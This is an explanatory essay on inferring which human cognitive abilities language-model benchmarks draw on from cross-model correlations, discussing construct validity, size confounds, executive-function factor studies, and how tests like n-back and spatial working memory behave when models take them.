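# Correlating language-model benchmark scores with human cognitive abilities: method, validity and limits

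## Benchmarks, cognitive tests and the argument from correlation

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some researchers also give models psychological tests designed for people, such as tests of working memory (holding information in mind while using it) or theory of mind (working out what another person believes or wants). They then check, across many models, which test scores rise and fall with the benchmark scores. If two scores rise together, the benchmark may draw on the ability that the test is meant to measure. Psychologists have reasoned this way about people for more than a century, but it became practical for language models only once there were enough different models to compare.

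### What goes into a benchmark score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a "phenomenon", the thing its makers want to know about. In one well-known benchmark, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, the metric is the share of exactly right answers, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Anyone can inspect the task and the metric but not the phenomenon, and the score is useful only if the task and metric measure that phenomenon.

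MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One item asks how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The right answer is 76. Subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75, which leaves out one end of the list. The experimenters count the letter from A to D that the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The score is the percentage of right answers, and random guessing scores 25% on average.

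An ability test also yields a number, but it is meant to measure one named ability. The usual test of working memory is the n-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the person responds whenever the current letter is the same as the one n steps earlier. In a 2-back example from *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the correct response to the third letter of the sequence G, V, g is "match" if upper and lower case count as the same. The person has to remember the last two letters, compare each new letter with the older of the two, and then replace that older letter with the new one. Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave language models this task in blocks of 24 letters, 8 of them matches. The model had to reply "m" to a match and "-" to anything else.

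Neither total shows how a model reached its answers. A model could get the list question right by applying the rule for counting both ends, by counting, or because the question was in its training data. Two models can both score 60% on MMLU, one because it has absorbed many facts and the other because it calculates well. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, averaged 43.9%, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. Even on the n-back test, which looks like a purer measure, a model that replied "-" to every letter would be right 16 times out of 24, an accuracy of 67%, without using any memory. Gong and colleagues relied mainly on a measure that sets correct matches against false alarms, partly because plain accuracy can be distorted in this way.

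Benchmarks also make demands that nobody meant to test. Bean and colleagues point out that most tasks call on general skills, such as following instructions, as well as the skill of interest, and that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require an answer format that can itself be hard for a model. A benchmark can therefore show that a model does badly on some tasks but not why, and it gives little basis for predicting how the model will do on an untried task, as Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. When they labelled benchmark tasks by the main ability each one tests, they labelled MMLU "mixed".

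### Models in the place of people

Psychologists cannot see abilities either, only that differences between people on one test often go with differences on another. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) tested how well 24 schoolchildren could tell apart sounds, lights and weights, and compared the results with other people's gradings of how clever the children were. All nine correlations were positive, averaging 0.38. He held that a correlation too large for chance indicates "something common to both series", and compared this to two people whose fortunes rise and fall together because both own shares in the same stock. He called finding out what the common element was a "later and very different task".

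Cronbach (1957), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, contrasted correlational research with experiments. An experimenter changes a condition and observes the effect, while a correlational psychologist looks for order in the variation that already exists between individuals. Burnell and colleagues explicitly applied the correlational approach to language models, analysing 29 models on 27 tasks as a psychologist would analyse 29 people. The variation between the models is whatever their developers happened to produce.

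The analysis starts with a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per test. The invented example below shows scores in per cent.

| Model | Benchmark | Working-memory test | Theory-of-mind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 65 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 70 |

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two columns of scores rise together. One version, Kendall's tau, uses only the order of the scores. Four models make six pairs. The benchmark and the working-memory test put five of the pairs in the same order and one, B and C, in the opposite order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The benchmark and the theory-of-mind test agree on three pairs and disagree on three, so tau is 0. If the working-memory scores were unrelated to the benchmark and fell in random order, a tau of 0.67 or more would still occur one time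 in six, so these results are weak evidence that the benchmark requires working memory but not theory of mind.

To get from the columns to an ability, researchers posit a latent ability, a property that nobody observes directly and that accounts for scores varying together. In the simplest model,

score = loading × ability + remainder,

where the ability has one value for each model, the loading expresses how strongly a given test depends on it, and the remainder collects everything else, luck included. If the scores and the ability are on a standard scale, and the remainders of two tests are unrelated, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.56. In practice researchers start from the 0.56 and work back to the ability, and the trouble is that the equation is indifferent to its name. "Working memory" fits in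 that place, and so does "number of parameters", the usual measure of a model's size.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives an imaginary example in which test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This could mean that X measures proneness to anxiety, but it could also mean that X measures academic ambition. If X also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, ambition becomes a much less likely explanation. A single correlation is therefore weak evidence of what a test measures, and near-zero correlations can be as informative as high ones.

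Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. This requires more than correlation, and it may be too strict for tests of people. But a claim about what a benchmark draws on is a causal claim, so it needs something like this standard.

### Six premises

For a correlation between an ability test and a benchmark to support such a claim, six things have to be true.

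1. The human taxonomy separates distinct abilities.
2. An ability test measures that ability in a model.
3. Across models, test and benchmark scores rise together.
4. The link is specific, beyond good models being good at everything.
5. Model size, training data or the choice of models did not produce it.
6. What distinguishes models from one another also describes what happens inside each.

Therefore the benchmark draws on the ability. "Draws on" means, roughly, that a given model would score lower on the benchmark if the ability were weaker in it and everything else stayed the same. If one of the premises is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the correlation is no longer a reason to believe it.

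The names of the abilities come from research on people. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025), which studies nine models and is the fullest attempt at this kind of inference, takes its names from a taxonomy based on human neuroscience. If that taxonomy separates abilities that belong together, a finding about "working memory" as opposed to "planning" has no clear meaning even for people. Even a sound taxonomy of human abilities might not apply to models. A test is named for the ability it is thought to measure based on studies of people, but a model might pass it by quite different means. Momentè and colleagues write that there is "no guarantee" that the available datasets assess the intended abilities in language models.

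The premise that scores rise together is the only one a researcher can check by arithmetic alone, but it proves little if the scores on every test rise with those on every other. If all three tests in the toy table had ranked the models the same way, the benchmark would have matched theory of mind exactly as well as working memory, and choosing either one would have been arbitrary. This is a problem in practice because most benchmark scores do rise together, a pattern that psychologists summarise with a single general factor.

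Confounders, third properties that affect both scores, can also distort a correlation. In Spearman's second group of children, those with sharper senses seemed to be less intelligent, with a correlation of −0.39. Age was strongly linked to both measures, and when he corrected for it the correlation became +0.41. He thought the group was too small for the numbers to count for much, but took the reversal as a warning. For language models, the obvious counterpart of age is size. Hou and colleagues gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, and the main dimension along which the scores varied correlated 0.80 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that the "capabilities" which statistical models extract from benchmark scores are often little more than stand-ins for size. Suppose that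 in the toy table A is the smallest model and D the largest, with B and C in between. Size then correlates with working memory at 0.67, exactly as the benchmark does, so we can't tell from the four rows which explanation is right. The choice of models also affects the correlation between benchmark and working memory, which rises to 1 without model C and falls to 0.33 without model D.

The last premise is easy to miss. A correlation across models can only reflect abilities that differ between them. If all four models had equally good working memory, their working-memory scores would be identical and couldn't correlate with their benchmark scores, even if every benchmark answer depended on working memory. A correlation that does appear describes a set of models, whereas "draws on" describes how one model arrives at its answers. Cronbach's experimenter would instead weaken the ability in a single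 model and measure the change in its benchmark score.

### Weaker claims

Many authors stop well short of the full conclusion, at least when they are careful. Momentè and colleagues call their analysis "speculative", but within a few lines they also make a causal claim, that working memory "seems to be beneficial for games".

The most modest claim is descriptive and says only that these scores are positively correlated in this set of models. Burnell and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.56 between their 27 tasks across 29 models. If the scores are accurate and the arithmetic is correct, that result holds for those models whatever the tasks measure.

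Prediction requires somewhat more, because the pattern has to hold for new models or new tasks, but it does not require naming the abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses three unnamed dimensions to predict results across benchmarks, in data where a single factor accounts for almost 70% of the variance. Kearns judges his estimates partly by how well they predict scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting. Labels taken from human psychology may not improve prediction at all. Hou and colleagues sorted their tasks into five groups by psychological origin, such as working memory and social reasoning, and tested whether the groups helped to predict the scores of unseen model families. The groups reduced prediction error by 3%, with an interval that included zero, and about one in seven of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least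 as well. Hou and colleagues rightly add that this does not show that their groups are equivalent to random ones.

A third use is to find redundant tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. They conclude that many benchmarks measure the same underlying construct. Redundancy doesn't require this, because two tests can be interchangeable for a given set of models without measuring the same thing. Cronbach and Meehl accept one test in place of another only when the two correlate so highly that almost no reliable variance in either is left unexplained by the other. The average correlation in Burnell's data is 0.56, so two typical tasks share only about 31% of their variance, and dropping one would lose most of the information it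 provides.

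## Executive functions and socio-emotional skills in people

The evidence that abilities such as working memory and planning are distinct comes from studies of people. Psychologists check whether tests of the same ability correlate with one another and correlate less with tests of other abilities. The evidence is fairly good for a few executive functions, the processes people use to control their thoughts and actions. It is much weaker for socio-emotional skills, the abilities people use to understand and deal with one another.

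### The sixteen abilities

Momentè and colleagues list seven executive functions, three of them "core" and four "higher-order", and nine socio-emotional skills.

| Group | Ability | Meaning | Usable dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core executive | Working memory | Holding information in mind briefly and working with it | Yes |
| Core executive | Inhibitory control | Holding back automatic responses and ignoring distractions | No |
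| Core executive | Cognitive flexibility | Switching between tasks and adapting to new situations | Yes |
| Higher-order executive | Planning | Setting goals and working out the steps towards them | Yes |
| Higher-order executive | Causal reasoning | Working out what causes what | Yes |
| Higher-order executive | Logical reasoning | Reasoning by deduction and induction | Yes |
| Higher-order executive | Common-sense reasoning | Applying everyday knowledge, such as how objects behave | Yes |
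| Socio-emotional | Social common-sense reasoning | Knowing social norms and what people expect | Yes |
| Socio-emotional | Social problem-solving | Finding responses to social situations that help people get along | No |
| Socio-emotional | Emotional intelligence | Recognising, interpreting and managing emotions, one's own and other people's | Yes |
| Socio-emotional | Emotion regulation | Adjusting one's own emotional responses | No |
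| Socio-emotional | Self-awareness | Recognising one's own emotions, thoughts and behaviour | No |
| Socio-emotional | Empathy | Understanding and sharing what others feel | No |
| Socio-emotional | Theory of mind | Understanding that others may believe, want or intend different things | Yes |
| Socio-emotional | Attribution and judgement | Explaining behaviour and telling deliberate acts from accidents | Yes |
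| Socio-emotional | Pragmatics | Working out what a speaker means from context and convention | Yes |

They found usable datasets for only 11 of the 16. They found none for inhibitory control, and the datasets they found for the remaining four need people to judge the answers. Theory of mind and attribution share one dataset, with different questions for each about the same short stories.

The list is based on Jamie Ward's textbook *The Student's Guide to Cognitive Neuroscience* and on a distinction that Kyle Mahowald and colleagues drew in 2024 between formal linguistic competence (knowing the words and rules of a language) and functional linguistic competence (using language to do things in the world). Functional competence requires abilities that are not specific to language, such as reasoning and understanding other people, and the list tries to cover these.

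Momentè and colleagues divide the list in two because executive functions and socio-emotional skills recruit different brain networks. This supports separating the two groups, but it doesn't show that one contains seven distinct abilities and the other nine. Some of the definitions overlap. For example, the table's definition of emotional intelligence already includes emotion regulation. The boundary between the groups isn't sharp either. In *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, Friedman and Robbins (2021) mention theory of mind as a possible further component of executive function, and consider its relation to the established components unclear.

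### Updating, shifting and inhibition

Some of the older evidence that executive functions are distinct comes from people with brain damage. Some patients fail the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes from time to time, but manage the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving disks between pegs. Others show the opposite pattern. In people generally, scores on such tests usually correlate at 0.40 or less.

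A low correlation may mean that two tests measure different executive functions, or it may reflect the other processes that each test measures. An executive function controls other mental processes, so any test of it also measures those processes. Psychologists call this the task-impurity problem. In the Stroop task, for example, people see colour words printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink, saying "green" when the word RED appears in green. Someone who answers slowly may be bad at suppressing the urge to read the word, or just slow at recognising colours.

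Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, tried to get around it by using several tests for each function. They gave 137 undergraduates nine fairly simple tasks, three for each of three functions:

- **Updating** means replacing old information in working memory with new. In one task, 15 words appeared one by one, and students had to remember the last word from each of several categories, such as metals or countries.
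- **Shifting** means switching between tasks. In one task, students went down a list of numbers, adding 3 to one and subtracting 3 from the next. Their score was the extra time this took compared with only adding or only subtracting.
- **Inhibition** means deliberately holding back an automatic response, as in the Stroop task.

The three tasks for each function look quite different, so what they have in common should be the function itself. This works only if the tasks share little else, as Miyake and Friedman (2012) point out in *The Nature and Organization of Individual Differences in Executive Functions*. Miyake and colleagues extracted the common part using confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher states in advance which tests depend on which underlying factor. A program then estimates the loadings and measures how far the model's predicted correlations are from the observed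 ones.

No two tasks correlated above 0.34, but correlations between the factors ranged from 0.42 (shifting and inhibition) to 0.63 (updating and inhibition). A model with three correlated factors fitted better than a model with one factor or three uncorrelated factors. Miyake and colleagues concluded that the three functions have something in common but are clearly separable.

"Clearly" is a little strong for updating and inhibition. The 95% interval for their correlation ran from 0.30 to 0.96, which only just excludes a perfect correlation. When Miyake and colleagues treated the two as a single factor, the measure of misfit rose by 4.00, from 20.29 to 24.29. A rise of 3.84 is enough to reject the simpler model at the usual 5% level, so the data only narrowly supported keeping them apart.

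The three functions are also narrower than the core abilities in the list of 16. For example, *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions* treats shifting as one aspect of cognitive flexibility.

In the second half of the study, Miyake and colleagues asked which of the three functions contributed to scores on more complex tests, a close precedent for asking which abilities a benchmark draws on. On the card-sorting test, shifting alone was enough to account for the link between the three functions and how often people kept sorting by a rule that no longer applied. The Tower of Hanoi, which researchers often describe as a test of planning, was most strongly related to inhibition. Doing two tasks at once, another supposed test of executive control, was related to none of the three. So even for people, the usual description of a complex test can be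 a poor guide to what it measures. Miyake and colleagues could show this because they had three tests of each function and well over a hundred people. With one dataset per ability, as in the nine-model study, nobody can separate the ability from the peculiarities of the dataset.

Friedman and colleagues later fitted a model in which all nine tasks depend on a common factor, the updating tasks also depend on an updating factor, and the shifting tasks also depend on a shifting factor. They didn't need a separate factor for inhibition, because the common factor already accounted for everything the inhibition tasks shared.

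Psychologists disagree about what the common factor is. It may be inhibition, since nearly every executive task involves suppressing something. Miyake and Friedman favour the ability to keep a goal in mind and use it to direct other processing, which matters most when there is a strong temptation to do something else. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake* gives a more deflationary answer. On any of these views, a working-memory test measures both working memory and the common factor, so the common factor may explain its correlation with a benchmark. The obvious check would be to add a test of inhibition, the ability closest to the common factor, but inhibition is the one ability for which Momentè and colleagues found no dataset.

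### How well the models replicate

There is no standard list of executive functions. In their review *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018) cite an earlier survey that found 68 in the literature, or 18 after removing overlaps. Updating, shifting and inhibition are the most studied, but Miyake and colleagues never presented them as a complete set.

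Karr and colleagues collected factor analyses from 46 samples totaling 9,756 participants. Nearly every published model fitted its data excellently, which is suspicious because most of the samples were small. On average, a study had only a 44% chance of ruling out a less-than-close fit, even if its model was exactly right.

They then re-analysed 21 of the samples. For each, they treated the published correlations as the true values, simulated 5,000 new samples of the same size, and fitted seven competing models to every simulated sample. They accepted a model if the program found a possible solution (one with no correlations above 1, for example) and the solution met a conventional standard of fit. The table gives average results for three of the models across the ten adult samples, under the more lenient standards. The ranges in the last column come from two measures of fit.

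| Model | Possible solution | Possible solution and acceptable fit |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 95% | 8–13% |
| Three correlated factors | 45% | 25–32% |
| Common factor plus updating and shifting | 57% | 41–42% |

Researchers with data like these would therefore accept Miyake's original model only about a quarter to a third of the time. Karr and colleagues suspect that journals have favoured well-fitting models that may not replicate. That seems likely, but the single-factor model did worst of the three, so the results do not suggest that adults have only one executive function. Small samples and noisy tests can make a correct model fail, especially a complicated one.

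A recent replication shows how hard it can be to distinguish these functions. In *Miyake Revisited*, Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues (2026) gave students nine similar tasks and analysed the results of 247 of them. They preferred the three-factor model, partly because every task loaded significantly on its factor. But the factors correlated at between 0.51 and 0.85, and the model's misfit was only 5.43 lower than that of the single-factor model. The test that Miyake and colleagues used requires a difference of at least 7.81 for significance. The model with a common factor produced an impossible loading of 14.72, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

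The same data provide no evidence that the n-back task, which Momentè and colleagues use to measure working memory, is a particularly pure test of updating. Errors on a 2-back task correlated 0.12 with errors on another updating task, remembering the last four letters of a sequence. They correlated 0.23 with a shifting task and 0.22 with an inhibition task. All three correlations are small, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

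The structure also seems to change with age. In a meta-analysis of studies of toddlers and preschool children, Bandettini, Giofrè and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.66 between working memory and inhibition. None of the preschool studies in Karr's review found a separate shifting factor, and in the re-analysis of older children and adolescents, a single-factor model fit about as well as the alternatives. This may be partly an artefact, because researchers tend to give children fewer tests, which makes separate factors harder to detect. Still, if the same abilities can be more or less distinct in people of different ages, we cannot assume that the adult pattern holds for language models.

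### Robust effects, unreliable rankings

Many tests of executive function began as experiments designed to show how people behave on average. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox* why a task that is excellent for this purpose may be bad at measuring differences between people.

For an experimenter, an effect is reliable if it turns up again whenever someone repeats the study. The Stroop effect, the slowing that occurs when the word and the ink disagree, is about as reliable in this sense as psychology gets, and in one large project every laboratory that tried to reproduce it succeeded. For someone studying differences between people, a test is reliable if it ranks them in the same order each time. A common measure of this kind of reliability is

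reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance).

The variance between sessions reflects changes that affect everyone, such as improvement with practice, and the error variance reflects changes that differ from person to person. Reliability falls when error increases, or when people differ less from one another.

Suppose two tasks each slow people down by 100 milliseconds on average, with an error variance of 400 and no change between sessions. If the variance of people's true scores is 1,600 on task A and 100 on task B, the reliability is 1,600/2,000, or 0.80, for task A and 100/500, or 0.20, for task B. Yet task B estimates the average slowing more precisely. With 50 participants, its standard error is about 3 milliseconds, compared with 6 for task A, because people's true scores vary less on task B. Psychologists who choose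 tasks with the most dependable effects will therefore tend to choose tasks like B.

Hedge and colleagues tested 154 students, in three groups, on seven well-known tasks and retested them about three weeks later. *Reliability and statistical power* cites their work for the finding that effects such as Stroop's are easy to demonstrate but often have low test–retest reliability. In Demeyer's study, students were on average 96 milliseconds slower when word and ink disagreed, a very clear effect with 247 people. But the reliability was only 0.20 when the researchers split each student's trials into two halves and compared the scores.

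Low reliability limits how strongly a test can correlate with anything else. In classical test theory, which treats each score as a true value plus random error,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Another inhibition task in the same study, which required students not to look towards a distracting signal, had a reliability of 0.81. Even if it measured the same ability as the Stroop task, the expected correlation between them would be only √(0.20 × 0.81), or 0.40. The actual correlation was 0.10, or about 0.25 after correcting for unreliability. Unreliability therefore explains some of the disagreement between the two tasks, but probably not all of it.

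A task's reliability can also vary. The Stroop task in Miyake's study had a reliability of 0.72, while two of the updating tasks had reliabilities of only 0.31 and 0.42. Versions and scoring methods vary a great deal. Karr and colleagues counted six ways of computing a Stroop score in 16 studies of adults. Better design can improve reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports five experiments with modified tasks that encourage people to process the conflicting information. Two of the tasks, one of which combined the Stroop task with another, ranked people reliably in fewer than 100 trials.

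The formula applies to any group of test-takers, including language models. A test that barely separates undergraduates could rank models very consistently if the models differ widely.

### Theory of mind and emotional intelligence

There is good reason to expect people's scores on different tests of theory of mind to correlate. In the standard false-belief task, one person sees where an object is and leaves, and another person then moves it. The participant has to predict where the first person will look on returning, which requires connecting what that person saw, believes and wants. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* argues that people explain behaviour using a single network of concepts such as perception, belief and desire, so tests that draw on it should be related even if they look different.

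In *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, Warnell and Redcay (2019) tested whether different measures of theory of mind are related in preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. They gave each group varied tasks because existing tests differ in complexity, emotional content, and whether people have to state an answer or reveal it indirectly. Warnell's laboratory reported in a short announcement, *Lab Paper Accepted!* (Texas State University), that the measures were not related in any of the three groups.

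This result is worse than the one for executive functions, where tests of the same function do tend to correlate, though weakly. Theory of mind could still be a single ability, because correlations would also be low if the tests were unreliable or if nearly everyone got full marks. In *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies*, Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues say only that the findings can be interpreted as a sign of low coherence. But until someone finds a set of tests that correlate with each other, a score on one test measures little more than performance on that test, and a benchmark that correlates with one theory-of-mind dataset might not correlate with another.

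Age can also affect the correlations between tasks. Osterhaus and colleagues describe a series of increasingly difficult theory-of-mind tasks. The hardest was understanding sarcasm, which 41% of typically developing children between seven and a half and eleven and a half got right. Older children got further along the series, so in a group of mixed ages, scores on two such tasks could rise together simply because older children do better on both. Spearman had to correct for this confounding by age.

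Psychologists disagree about whether emotional intelligence is an ability. Peter Salovey and John Mayer, who brought the term into research in 1990, think it is the ability to perceive emotions, use them in thinking, understand them and manage them. The best-known test of emotional intelligence as an ability, which they developed with David Caruso, includes problems such as judging how strongly a face expresses each of several emotions. Because there is no independent way to find out the right answers, the test's makers compare each answer with those of a large group of people or of experts. Critics object that this rewards conformity and could penalize someone who reads faces better than most people. Defenders reply that emotional expressions are social signals, so what most people take them to mean is good evidence of what they do mean. They also point out that people who do well on such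 tests tend to do fairly well on ordinary intelligence tests, as one would expect if emotional intelligence is a mental ability.

Other psychologists, notably Konstantinos Petrides, treat emotional intelligence as part of personality and measure it with questionnaires about how people see themselves. Questionnaire scores correlate only weakly with scores on the ability tests, so the two methods are unlikely to measure the same thing. Momentè and colleagues treat emotional intelligence as an ability, and their dataset has the same scoring problem as the ability tests. A model reads a short dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels each of four emotions. Its score depends on how close its ratings are to a set of reference ratings.

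### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Psychologists can also build a taxonomy from correlations, by giving people many tests, seeing which scores go together, and only then naming the abilities. The best-known result is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which combines the work of three psychologists. Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into fluid intelligence, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is what they have learned. John Horn added further abilities, such as visual processing and processing speed. In 1993 John Carroll published a re-analysis of more than 460 sets of test scores, in which he found three levels: dozens of narrow abilities, a small number of broad ones, and a general factor at the top.

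The two taxonomies agree best on working memory, which is a broad ability in current versions of CHC. Logical reasoning belongs mostly under fluid intelligence. Inhibition and shifting have no broad ability of their own, and social skills are almost entirely missing from CHC, although some recent versions tentatively include emotional intelligence. According to *Binet's Error*, Friedman and colleagues found that updating predicted fluid and crystallised intelligence, but shifting and inhibition did not. Friedman and Robbins argue that the common executive factor overlaps with general intelligence but is distinct from it.

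CHC is based on far more data than the list of 16, but factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests cover. Carroll's data came largely from conventional tests of reasoning, knowledge, memory and perception, so the absence of social skills from CHC is weak evidence that they don't exist. The general factor is also disputed. Horn accepted that the broad abilities correlate but denied that a single general ability explains why.

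For interpreting benchmarks, the most important difference between the two taxonomies is how they treat knowledge. CHC counts it as a separate broad ability, while the closest of the 16 abilities is common-sense reasoning, which covers everyday facts but not law or college chemistry. MMLU covers mostly academic subjects, so models' scores on it may differ largely because some models know more than others. A study that uses the 16 abilities has no test of academic knowledge, so if models that know more also reason better, the effect of knowledge on MMLU scores will appear as a correlation with reasoning.

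## What a human cognitive test measures when a model takes it

A person taking a memory test has to remember the earlier items because they are no longer in view. A language model can usually still read them, because the testing program sends it the whole conversation so far before each answer. Many tests for people depend on limits on memory, time or prior knowledge of the test. Where a limit doesn't apply to models, the test can measure something different in them, and its usual name becomes misleading.

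### Three tests, as people and models take them

In the n-back task, a person has to keep the last n letters in mind. A model doing the 2-back version has every letter in its context, along with its own earlier replies. It has to find the letter two steps back among many similar ones and compare it with the current one, but it doesn't have to hold any letters in memory.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test (WCST) is a test of cognitive flexibility. The player matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and is told only whether each match was right, not which of the three counts. After a run of right answers, the rule changes without warning, and the player has to notice and find the new one. A model can reread its earlier answers and the feedback on them, but it still has to work out the rule, which never appears in the conversation.

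The Spatial Working Memory test (SWM) is a search game. The computer hides a token in one of several boxes, and the player opens boxes one at a time to find it. The computer then hides a new token in a box that hasn't held one yet, and repeats this until every box has held a token. A careful player never reopens a box that has already produced its token, or one already found empty during the current search. People have to remember which boxes those are, but a model can look them up.

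*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* introduced the NeuroCognition benchmark, which includes SWM, WCST and a test of abstract reasoning. The researchers gave SWM and WCST to ten models and eleven people, in text and picture versions and at two difficulty levels. Easy SWM has 8 boxes and one kind of token, and hard SWM has 12 boxes and two kinds. Hard WCST adds a fourth possible rule, the card's background colour.

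The SWM score rewards finding tokens and penalises avoidable mistakes:

SWM score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − errors / valid guesses).

A player makes an error by opening a box that can't contain any more tokens, reopening a box already known to be empty, or choosing a box that doesn't exist. A player who finds 6 of 8 tokens in 60 guesses, 15 of them errors, scores 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56.

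In WCST, a player completes a rule by giving five right answers in a row:

score for a completed rule = 5 / guesses used on that rule.

A player who needs 6 guesses for a rule scores 0.83 for it, one who needs 10 scores 0.50, and an unfinished rule scores 0. The final score is the average over all the rules, six in the easy version and eight in the hard one. Even a perfect player can't expect to reach 1, because players usually discover that the rule has changed by getting an answer wrong.

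### Holding information and using it

Haznitrama and colleagues accept that the conversation history changes the SWM test. They divide working memory into holding information and manipulating it, which includes selecting, updating and acting on it. Because the history stores the information, they think the adapted test isolates manipulation. To check this, they had people take each test both in its usual form and with the full history on screen. The models always had the history. The table shows average scores on the hard versions, with GPT-5 as an example of a strong model and o4-Mini of a weaker one.

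| Hard version | People, no history | People, with history | GPT-5 | o4-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWM, text | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| SWM, picture | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| SWM, picture and text | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| WCST, text | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| WCST, picture | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

Showing people the history raised their average score across all the SWM versions from 0.900 to 0.981, and every participant blamed their mistakes on forgetting. For people, then, the usual SWM test mostly tests how well they hold information. On WCST the history helped less, raising the average from 0.782 to 0.838, which makes sense if the main difficulty is finding the rule. Some models scored close to zero even when given the whole history. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models have trouble using information they already have, whereas people's difficulty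 is remembering it.

The conclusion about people is convincing, though the sample is small. The conclusion about models needs narrowing, because many of their failures came from misreading the picture. On the easy picture version of SWM, Grok 4.1 Fast spent an average of 51 of its 64 guesses on boxes that didn't exist. On the hard version, o4-Mini did so in 98 of 144 guesses. If a model can't tell where the boxes are, the test can't show whether it can keep track of them. Haznitrama and colleagues class these errors as failures of basic skills and find that they are more typical of the weaker models.

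The hard text version gives better evidence, because the player only has to choose a number. Qwen3-VL-235B made about 80 guesses per game, and in 19 of them it chose a box that the history showed had already produced both of its tokens. It failed to use information that was available to it. When the program added a running summary of the game, GLM 4.6V improved from 0.57 to 0.80 and GLM 4.5V from 0.54 to 0.85. However, the average gain across the eight models tested with the summary was not statistically significant, and the best models had made almost no mistakes without it.

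Models also make errors on the WCST when they already have the information they need. Three correct answers in a row counted as finding a rule. On the easy text version, after finding a rule, Qwen3-VL-235B got 77% of its remaining answers under that rule wrong. In the weaker models' attempts at the picture version, most errors also came after the model had found the rule.

The researchers also tested whether the same conditions are hard for models and people. They ranked ten conditions, six for SWM and four for WCST, by each test-taker's scores. The median rank correlation between two people was 0.787. Gemini 3 Pro's correlation with people was 0.79 and GPT-5's was 0.72, while those of the other eight models were near zero or negative. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as evidence that the top two models have "human-like cognitive sensitivity".

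The scoring formulas may explain much of that agreement. People scored higher on all six SWM conditions than on any of the four WCST conditions, with or without the history, partly because a perfect WCST score is well below 1. A model that did the same but ranked the conditions within each test at random would still agree with people at 0.73 on average. The pictures explain much of the disagreement. On the four text conditions, nine of the ten models scored higher on both versions of SWM than on either version of WCST, as people did.

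A benchmark that correlates with SWM across models might therefore require tracking a changing situation through a long text or, if the test used pictures, reading a grid. The correlation does not show that the benchmark requires holding information in mind, which is most of what SWM measures in people.

### Whether models understand the instructions

A low score can also mean that the test-taker did a different task. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did much worse on the 2-back and 3-back tasks than on 1-back, and concluded that its working memory had a capacity of about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, used the same letter sequences but had eight models name the letter from n steps back before deciding whether it matched the current one. Wrong answers then showed which letter the model had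 used.

All eight models were perfect on 1-back. On 2-back, four named the right letter at most 15% of the time. The worst, Qwen 1.5 14B, almost always named the letter one step back, so it was doing the 1-back task well despite its instructions and a full worked example. If a person had done this, we would say they had misunderstood the task. The researchers then tried short practice sequences and corrected every mistake, as an experimenter might with a person. Qwen 1.5 14B failed to get two in a row right in ten attempts.

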